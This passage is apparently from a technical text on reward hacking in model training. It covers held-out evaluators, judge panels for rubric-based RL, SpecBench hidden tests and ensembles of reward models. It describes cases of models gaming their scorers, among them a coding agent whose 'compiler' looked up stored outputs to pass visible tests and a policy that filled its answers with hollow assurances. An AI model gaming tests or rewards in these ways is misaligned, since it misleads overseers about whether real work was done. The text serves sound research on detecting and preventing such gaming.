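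Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it ranks two outputs correctly, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang and colleagues instead weighted mistakes by their likely harm to training. Their measures usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

An error that is harmless in a short training run can become harmful in a longer one. In the proof about rare outputs, the threshold for a safely small starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. The exploit in the first table of this section started at 0.1% and rose only to 1.2% under light optimisation, but it took over almost completely with enough optimisation. A designer who extends a run should therefore label a new sample of high-scoring outputs from the current policy, because an exploit that was too rare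 to matter at the start may have become common.

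## Checking progress with an evaluator kept out of training

To find where true quality peaks, a designer needs a *held-out evaluator*. It rates the policy's outputs during training but never contributes to the reward, so training does not push the policy to exploit errors specific to the evaluator. It can be another classifier, a panel of judge models, a set of hidden tests or people who read a sample of outputs.

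The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, build the held-out evaluator from data that played no part in building the scorer.
2. Rate a set of ordinary outputs, new to both, with the scorer and the held-out evaluator. Record how far they disagree at each level of the scorer's rating.
3. At regular intervals during training, rate a sample of the policy's outputs with both.
4. If they disagree by more than they did on ordinary outputs, pause the run and read the outputs with the largest differences.

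The designer has to choose the evaluator before training the scorer, so as to keep the evaluator's data out of the scorer's training. Someone who picks an evaluator after seeing the results may also favour one that makes the run look good.

A few hundred outputs per check are usually enough. If two pass-or-fail evaluators disagree on about 15% of outputs, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points in a sample of 300. If that difference changes by more than about 6 points between two such samples, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

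### Disagreement on ordinary data

Step 2 is easy to skip, and a dispute over molecule design shows what can go wrong without it. In this field, a program proposes new molecules and a classifier predicts whether each would act on a target protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, split the known molecules for each of three proteins into two halves. They trained one classifier on the first half and used its score as the objective. They trained a "model control" on the same half with a different random seed, and a "data control" on the second half. All three classifiers were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the score was the share of trees that predicted "active".

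The researchers then searched for high-scoring molecules with three methods: a genetic algorithm, a neural network that learned from its own best outputs, and a swarm search. With every method and every protein, the optimised score rose faster than both control scores. The data control score lagged further behind the optimised score than the model control score, and it sometimes stopped rising or fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one classifier and its training data, and advised stopping once the control scores level off.

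In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) asked whether the classifiers had ever agreed. They repeated the experiment with 10% of the molecules withheld from all the classifiers. Few of these molecules had high scores, so the researchers added close chemical variants of them. The variants needed no labels because the researchers were only comparing the classifiers' scores.

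Much of the gap was already present in this untouched data. The average difference between the optimised score and the data-control score grew as the optimised score rose, reaching about 0.3 among the highest-scoring molecules for all three proteins. For one protein, EGFR, the untouched molecules with the highest optimised scores (0.5 to 0.6) had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would produce a large gap without exploiting anything.

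The cause is the selection effect from the previous section, in which the molecules that a classifier scores highest include many that it overrates. The small datasets made this worse, as each held only 667 to 842 molecules, with as few as 40 active ones.

The baseline therefore has to be a curve, because the usual disagreement depends on the score. Suppose a designer rates ordinary customer replies with a politeness classifier and a held-out classifier:

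| Scorer's rating | Average held-out rating | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Suppose training raises the scorer's average from 0.55 to 0.95 and the held-out average from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap between them has grown fivefold, but it is no larger than usual for replies the scorer rates this highly. If the held-out average has instead fallen to 0.45, it is 0.25 below the usual 0.70, and the designer should investigate.

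### The tolerance-interval test

Langevin and colleagues turned this comparison into a test:

1. Divide the range of optimised scores into 25 bands, and collect the control scores of the untouched molecules in each band.
2. At a given point in the search, take the optimised score of each generated molecule and draw ten control scores at random from the matching band.
3. Find the interval that contains 95% of these draws.
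4. Check whether the control scores of the generated molecules fall below it.

The control scores never fell below the interval, so ordinary disagreement between the classifiers could explain the gap that Renz and colleagues saw.

However, the test seems too lenient to rule out exploitation. Langevin and colleagues appear to have built the interval from the scores of individual molecules but compared it with averages over many molecules, which vary much less. Suppose the control scores in one band average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The 95% interval for single molecules then runs from about 0 to 0.44, but the average of 100 molecules should lie within about 0.024 of 0.20. An average of 0.08 would be strong evidence of a problem and would still pass the test. A designer should instead build the interval from averages, by drawing many samples of 100 control scores and recording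 the mean of each.

The test also needs ordinary examples that score as high as the policy's outputs. The untouched EGFR molecules provide no baseline for generated molecules that score 0.9, so in that range the designer has to rely on people or a different kind of evidence.

Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, one of the original three proteins, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and raised the minimum number of training molecules in each final branch from one to three, which reduced the influence of single odd molecules. In both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimised score throughout the search.

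This is good evidence that poorly determined classifiers caused much of the original gap. But the researchers also started the search from their held-out molecules instead of a random set of known compounds, so the better-matched classifiers may not explain all of the improvement. Putting very similar molecules in both halves also makes the two classifiers more likely to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a molecule is good.

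Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may still have exploited the classifiers in the original tasks. They also found that high scores from all three classifiers did not guarantee useful molecules. On ALDH1, for instance, the neural network produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, neither of which resembles a drug.

A held-out classifier also needs data that could otherwise train the scorer. Renz and colleagues used half of their molecules for the held-out classifier, so for the protein with 40 active molecules, only about 20 of those were left to train the scorer. When labelled examples are this scarce, it may be better to train the scorer on all of them and use people, or checks that need no training data, as the held-out evaluator.

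### A panel of judges for rubric training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI compared the judge that supplied the reward with a held-out panel of judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

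The training used two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. On the starting policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

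Every 25 training steps, all the judges rated answers to the same 300 test questions. From these ratings the researchers calculated an *exploitation rate*, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every question, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. A rubric with four criteria might give this result:

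| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last check | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | not met | met | 3 |
| Lists three side effects | 4 | not met | met | 0 |
| Explains the dose | 3 | not met | met | 1 |
| Names the likely cause | 5 | met | met | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 9. The panel unanimously rejects only the side effects, which have a weight of 4, so the rate is 4/9, or 44%. Two of the three judges also reject the dose, but the measure is cautious and counts only unanimous rejections as exploitation. The likely cause does not count either, because the training judge had already credited it. The rate therefore measures the share of the latest progress that is false, rather than the false credit built up over the run.

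With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

These rates also need a baseline, because a judge that makes errors will give some false credit even if the policy never learns to exploit it. The published error rates allow a rough estimate of that baseline. On the starting policy's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel's reward for that policy was about 0.25. If the panel accepted 25% of all criteria, the weak judge credited 28.5% (25 − 6.8 + 10.3), and about 36% of its credits (10.3/28.5) were false. The table repeats the calculation for the other runs.

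| Training run | False credits expected from ordinary errors | Exploitation rate observed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 36% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 44% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 18% | 15–21% |
| Strong judge, science | 17% | 19–28% |

The estimates ignore the weights of the criteria, and the published error rates count a credit as false if a majority of the panel rejects it, even if the rejection isn't unanimous. Even so, the strong judge's rate in medicine is about what its ordinary errors would produce, so it is poor evidence that the policy learned to exploit that judge. The weak judge's rate in medicine started near the expected level and rose far above it, which ordinary errors cannot explain.

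The panel's own rewards show how much the false credit harmed training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. By this measure, most of the improvement was real and lasted to the end, but training after step 250 brought no further gain. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in the exploitation rate, so the problem was not limited to the smaller model. However, the researchers trained each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs.

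Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 false credits. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of the three errors were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A designer can therefore test a judge for these errors in advance. For example, if a criterion requires three side effects, the designer can delete one from a good answer and check that the criterion fails.

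HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, provided a further check. Its questions and rubrics had no part in the training, and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores do not support that figure. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

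### A diagnostic that needs no judge

Calling three large models for every answer at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy answers a question with how it would answer if it could read the rubric.

At each check, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers per question. They then calculate how probable those answers are with the rubric in the instructions and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

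$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}).$$

If the tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap Δ is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap cannot be positive on average, because −Δ estimates a KL divergence, which is never negative. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

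In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, both peaked or levelled off midway through training, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or nearly so.

The gap would be misleading if it shrank because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The researchers had the panel grade those answers in the weak-judge runs, and their quality held steady. In the medical run, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83, with the untrained model at 0.75. Without the rubric, no policy in that run scored above 0.38.

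In the weak-judge medical runs, using the diagnostic to stop early would mainly have saved computing time, because it would have improved quality only slightly. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, while stopping where the training judge's reward peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

The diagnostic works only if the designer can write down the reward's criteria for the policy to read. This is easy for a rubric but harder for a politeness classifier, whose criteria are encoded in its parameters. Because the diagnostic measures progress towards the rubric, it cannot detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

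### When the rubric omits something important

The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so it could not detect flaws in the rubrics either. To look for such flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from the untrained policy with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric.

On the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, the judges preferred the trained policy 86% of the time when they had the rubric and the untrained policy 82% of the time when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

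| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular format, while less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted material. A longer answer has more chances to include the rewarded items. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims also rose.

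The size of the preference depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The judges also had to rate five qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall score. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against long answers. No people made the same comparison. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding faults, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy only 57% of the time.

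A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. To find out whether the criteria are right, a designer needs at least one evaluator that does not use them. The simplest such evaluator is a person who compares two answers and picks the more useful one.

### Hidden tests for software

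For software, the held-out evaluator can be a second set of tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features and added no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

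$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The agents' parameters did not change. An outer program repeatedly prompted an agent for revisions and, in most set-ups, used the visible tests to decide which version to develop or keep. The optimisation pressure came only from this selection, as in best-of-*n* sampling.

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000.

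The worst cases were plain exploits. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up each program's output in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

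Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, since a fully correct program would pass both sets. But the hidden tests are harder, so an incomplete program that exploits nothing will usually have a gap too, as the real compiler did. Weaker models had larger gaps, which lack of skill explains at least as well as exploitation does. To tell the two apart, a designer could measure the gap for unfinished programs that people wrote in good faith.

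Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Several other tasks barely changed. The database result is also imprecise, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one changes the score by about 9 points.

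An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with the paper tracked the gap over time as agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may be real speedups, since making a minor component faster can leave the total time almost unchanged.

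### Errors that both evaluators share

A held-out evaluator can be highly accurate and still fail to detect an exploit if it shares the scorer's errors. Suppose the policy has learned to produce only bad outputs that the scorer passes. An evaluator that wrongly passes 5% of bad outputs, independently of the scorer, will pass about 5% of these, so the gap between the two pass rates will be about 95 points. An evaluator that shares half of the scorer's errors will pass about half of the outputs, and one that shares all of them will pass every output, leaving no gap. All three evaluators could have the same 5% false-positive rate on ordinary outputs.

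The designer can estimate the overlap before training by taking the labelled sample of high-scoring outputs recommended earlier and counting how many of the bad ones the held-out evaluator also passes. If the evaluator passes most of them, it will add little, even if it is accurate overall.

Another C compiler shows how an evaluator can miss the same fault as the tests used in development. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, and it passed all of the more than 900 programs in the well-known test suite its developers used. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the roughly 50 failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The well-known suite could not reveal this fault because it contains only valid programs. Half of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests for the task came from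 that same suite, and the compiler had already passed them during development. Zhao and colleagues had also added 61 tests with invalid programs, and these exposed the fault.

Judge models are likely to share errors too, even if they come from different companies. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The panel members agreed less with human experts, scoring about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The two figures measure different things on different answers, but they suggest that the panel members share some errors. The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagreed with the panel, the panel may have been wrong about as often as the judge. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science,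 so the experts' grades give some support to the contrast between the weak and strong judges.

The safest evaluator works differently from the scorer. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026), a review, recommends this for molecules. If a learned predictor of binding supplied the reward, researchers can check the results by simulating how each molecule fits into the protein, or by testing some in the laboratory. The review warns against circular evaluation, in which researchers optimise a score and then report the same score as evidence of success. A designer who uses a politeness classifier to reward customer replies could track how many customers write again about the same problem. A second politeness classifier would be a weaker check because it probably learned from similar examples.

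### Wear from repeated use

A held-out evaluator also becomes less useful each time the designer uses it to make a choice. If the designer keeps the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, that score becomes part of the optimisation, even though it never enters the reward.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose several checkpoints are equally good and each passes half of 300 held-out questions on average, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The best score among them will overstate the true pass rate:

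| Checkpoints compared | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points |

The figures in the table apply when the checkpoints' errors are independent. If every checkpoint is scored on the same questions, neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same ones right and wrong, so the chosen checkpoint's score will be overstated by less than the table shows. Scoring that checkpoint again on new questions removes the overstatement.

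Fresh questions do not remove the evaluator's systematic errors. If it slightly overrates long answers, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint will favour a policy that writes long answers, and that policy will score well on new questions too. One choice among 20 checkpoints applies little selection pressure, because it conveys at most 4.3 bits about the evaluator (the base-2 logarithm of 20). But a team that adjusts the prompts, the learning rate and the scorer over 50 runs, each time keeping what the held-out evaluator rates highest, applies much more. The lookup-table compiler shows that selection can favour an exploit without any training.

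It is not clear how quickly this wear sets in. SpecBench compared a search that always kept the version with the best visible score, one that kept the latest version, and a tree search. Keeping the best-scoring version led to the largest gap for one agent, Codex, but the tree search did for another, OpenCode.

The held-out evaluator stays independent for longer if the designer uses it to decide when to pause training and not to rank every variant of the loop. Stopping when its score levels off, as Renz and colleagues advise, also depends less on luck than picking the point with the highest score. It's best to base the final decision about whether to use the policy on a separate set of questions, with human ratings, that nobody has looked at during development. Once the team has changed the policy in response to those ratings, it needs a new set. If the held-out evaluator's score is added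 to the reward, which the next section considers, the evaluator can no longer serve as an independent check.

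## Training on several signals instead of one

Adding a held-out evaluator to the reward can be worthwhile because an exploit that raises one score may not raise another, though the designer can then no longer use that evaluator as an independent check. How much a second scorer helps depends mainly on whether it has the same errors as the first.

### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble turns the ratings $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ scorers into one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

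$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The penalty is the variance of the ratings, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The table applies the three rules to some customer replies, with $\lambda$ at 2:

| Reply | Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
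| Useful | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fools two scorers | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Taking the mean ranks the reply with undeserved high scores from two scorers above the useful one. Taking the minimum or applying the penalty corrects this, but no rule helps when a reply gets undeserved high scores from all three.

The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the ratings, because variance grows with the square of the scale. At a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the reply that fools two scorers would get 0.76 and still score higher than the useful one. If the ratings ran from 0 to 10 instead, the same $\lambda$ would give it 4.0 and the useful reply 7.0. Taking the minimum needs no $\lambda$, but it does need scorers with comparable scales. If one reward model's ratings run well below the others', that model will supply the minimum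 almost every time. A designer can avoid this by standardising each scorer's ratings on the starting policy's outputs.

### Early experiments with reward models

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and most of the proxies only 44 million. In one condition, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

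With best-of-*n* sampling up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Quality did not decline in that range when the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty, but it did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble used the mean.

Under PPO, using the minimum score or penalising variance between scorers reduced the decline, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which gave up much more of the improvement. Four scorers did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

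With noisy labels, disagreement among the five proxies, measured by the variance of their ratings, grew about 2.5 times during PPO training when the reward was their mean, compared with about 20% when the reward included the penalty. This fits the idea that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards outputs that only some of the proxies overrated.

The design could not reveal errors that the gold model shared with the proxies, since an exploit that they all scored highly would have looked like an improvement. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* by comparing two kinds of ensemble. In one, the reward models differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. In the other, they also differed in the seed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Both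 kinds beat single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better. But some kinds of reward hacking remained in both, because every member made similar errors.

Pretraining several language models takes too much compute for most narrow loops, so researchers have mostly looked for ensembles that need less. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues gave a single reward model three scoring layers and reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models (*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, 2024). *UMM-RM* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which separate small adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring layers. This may be because scorers that share more parameters also share more errors.

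### What the theory assumes

A recent theorem gives the case for averaging. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare the best policy under the true reward $r^*$ with the best policy under a proxy $R$, using the same KL coefficient $\beta$ for both. The true reward lost by using the proxy is at most

$$C_\beta \,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(R - r^*)^2\big]},$$

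where $C_\beta$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The last factor is the typical size of the proxy's error. If $n$ scorers make independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Four scorers therefore halve the bound, and sixteen cut it to a quarter.

The theorem assumes that all ratings are bounded and that the scorers are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. It also assumes that the average over that distribution equals the true reward for every output. The theorem depends most on this last assumption. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different seeds may count as independent draws, but their average converges on the preferences recorded in those comparisons. If the annotators preferred long answers, the average score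 will also be higher for long answers.

If $n$ scorers share an error of size $b$ and each also has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the typical error of their average is $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$. When $b$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, this gives 0.22 for one scorer, 0.14 for four and 0.10 for a hundred. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave these shared, systematic errors to future work, and their main experiments do not include an ensemble. The theorem also describes an exact optimum, and in their tests PPO and GRPO fell well short of it.

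Judge models have plenty of errors in common. If the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ scorers carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

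*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Both results come from fixed sets of items. The results could be worse in a training loop, because training makes the outputs that every scorer overrates more common.

### When two scorers must both pass an output

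With pass-or-fail scorers, taking the minimum score rewards an output only if every scorer passes it. In the example from the section on thresholds, 10% of the policy's outputs were good, and the scorer passed 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. With that scorer alone, about 68% of the outputs that passed were good.

If a second scorer has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both scorers pass 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the good outputs and 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the bad ones. Good passes then make up 9.03% of all outputs and bad passes 0.23%, so about 98% of passes are good. If instead 4% of bad outputs pass both scorers, perhaps because both overrate apologies, bad passes make up 3.6% of all outputs, and only about 71% of passes are good.

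More scorers of the same kind don't help. The table assumes that the scorers' errors on good outputs are independent, and that in the last column the same 4% of bad outputs fool every scorer:

| Scorers that must all pass | Good outputs that pass | Good share of passes, independent errors | Good share of passes, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 99.9% | 70% |
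| 5 | 77% | almost 100% | 68% |
| 10 | 60% | almost 100% | 62% |

Five scorers with the shared error do no better than one, because each extra scorer rejects a few more good outputs while all five still accept the same 4% of bad outputs.

A second scorer whose errors are independent of the first's can be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors overlap with them. Suppose the second scorer is much less accurate and passes 20% of bad outputs, but its errors are independent of the first scorer's. Bad outputs that pass both scorers then make up only 0.9% of all outputs, and 91% of the outputs that pass both are good. A crude program that checks whether the reply mentions the customer's order number may therefore complement a politeness classifier better than a second politeness classifier would.

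The overlap check recommended for held-out evaluators also works here. In the example with shared errors, the second scorer would pass 80% of the bad outputs that the first passes, compared with 5% if the errors were independent.

Requiring two passes also makes rewards rarer. If the errors are independent, the overall pass rate falls from 14% to about 9%. The share of groups of eight with no passes therefore rises from 30% to 46%, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

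### Mixing in prompts with known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how shared errors can make an ensemble fail in an actual training run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They gave an evaluator each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. In the basic version, the model being trained was also the evaluator.

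Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers. In a much longer run, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators, the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before because the model found phrases that scored well with most of the evaluators.

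Averaging logarithms is already stricter than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A single low score would therefore have reduced the reward considerably. The researchers did not test using the minimum score or a variance penalty, but neither would have helped against phrases to which all four evaluators gave high scores.

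Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training prompts helped much more. The researchers put these answers in the evaluator's instructions, where the model could not see them while writing its solution. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of prompts had known answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

It may seem surprising that 1% is nearly enough. One likely reason is that the logarithm punishes a confident rejection heavily. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the evaluator has no reference answer. When it does have one, it gives a wrong solution 0.001 and a correct one 0.99. The table compares a model that uses the phrase on wrong answers with one that solves the problems:

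| Reward | Gain from the phrase, no known answer | Loss, known answer | Share of known answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.095 | 6.9 | 1.4% |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.989 | 8.3% |

With these figures, the phrase stops increasing the average reward once 1.4% of prompts have known answers, but a loop that rewards the plain probability would need about six times as many of these prompts. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, which Rentschler and Roberts did not do, would also weaken the prompts' effect, because it shrinks the large differences within the groups that have known answers. A share of 1% may therefore not be enough for a designer who uses GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward.

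The known answers also have to cover the same range of prompts as the rest of the training set. If every prompt with a known answer is about refunds, the policy can learn to answer refund questions honestly and keep using the exploit on everything else. Arithmetic is an easy case because each problem has one correct number, and a trick that works on one problem usually works on the others.

### Paying secondary rewards only for correct answers

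A designer may have a reliable measure of correctness and still want to reward other qualities, such as brevity or politeness. If the designer simply adds the scores together, the policy can earn the secondary rewards without being correct.

Verma describes this failure in a 4-billion-parameter language model that learned to answer questions using a search tool. The main component of the reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer's words match those of a reference answer. The reward also included a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later collapsed into overlong outputs. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse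 from step 1,302 to step 1,416.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the secondary rewards by a gate that depends on correctness. If $c$ is the F1 score and $b$ is the sum of the secondary rewards and penalties, the new reward is

$$R = c + c\,\sigma(c)\,b, \qquad \sigma(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c}}.$$

The gate $c\,\sigma(c)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because it opens gradually, a partly correct answer still earns something for good behaviour. The table shows how it changes the ranking:

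| Answer | $c$ | $b$ | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with tidy searches and quotations | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half right, with no searches | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right, with tidy searches and quotations | 1 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

The simple sum prefers the wrong answer to the half-right one. The gate reverses this.

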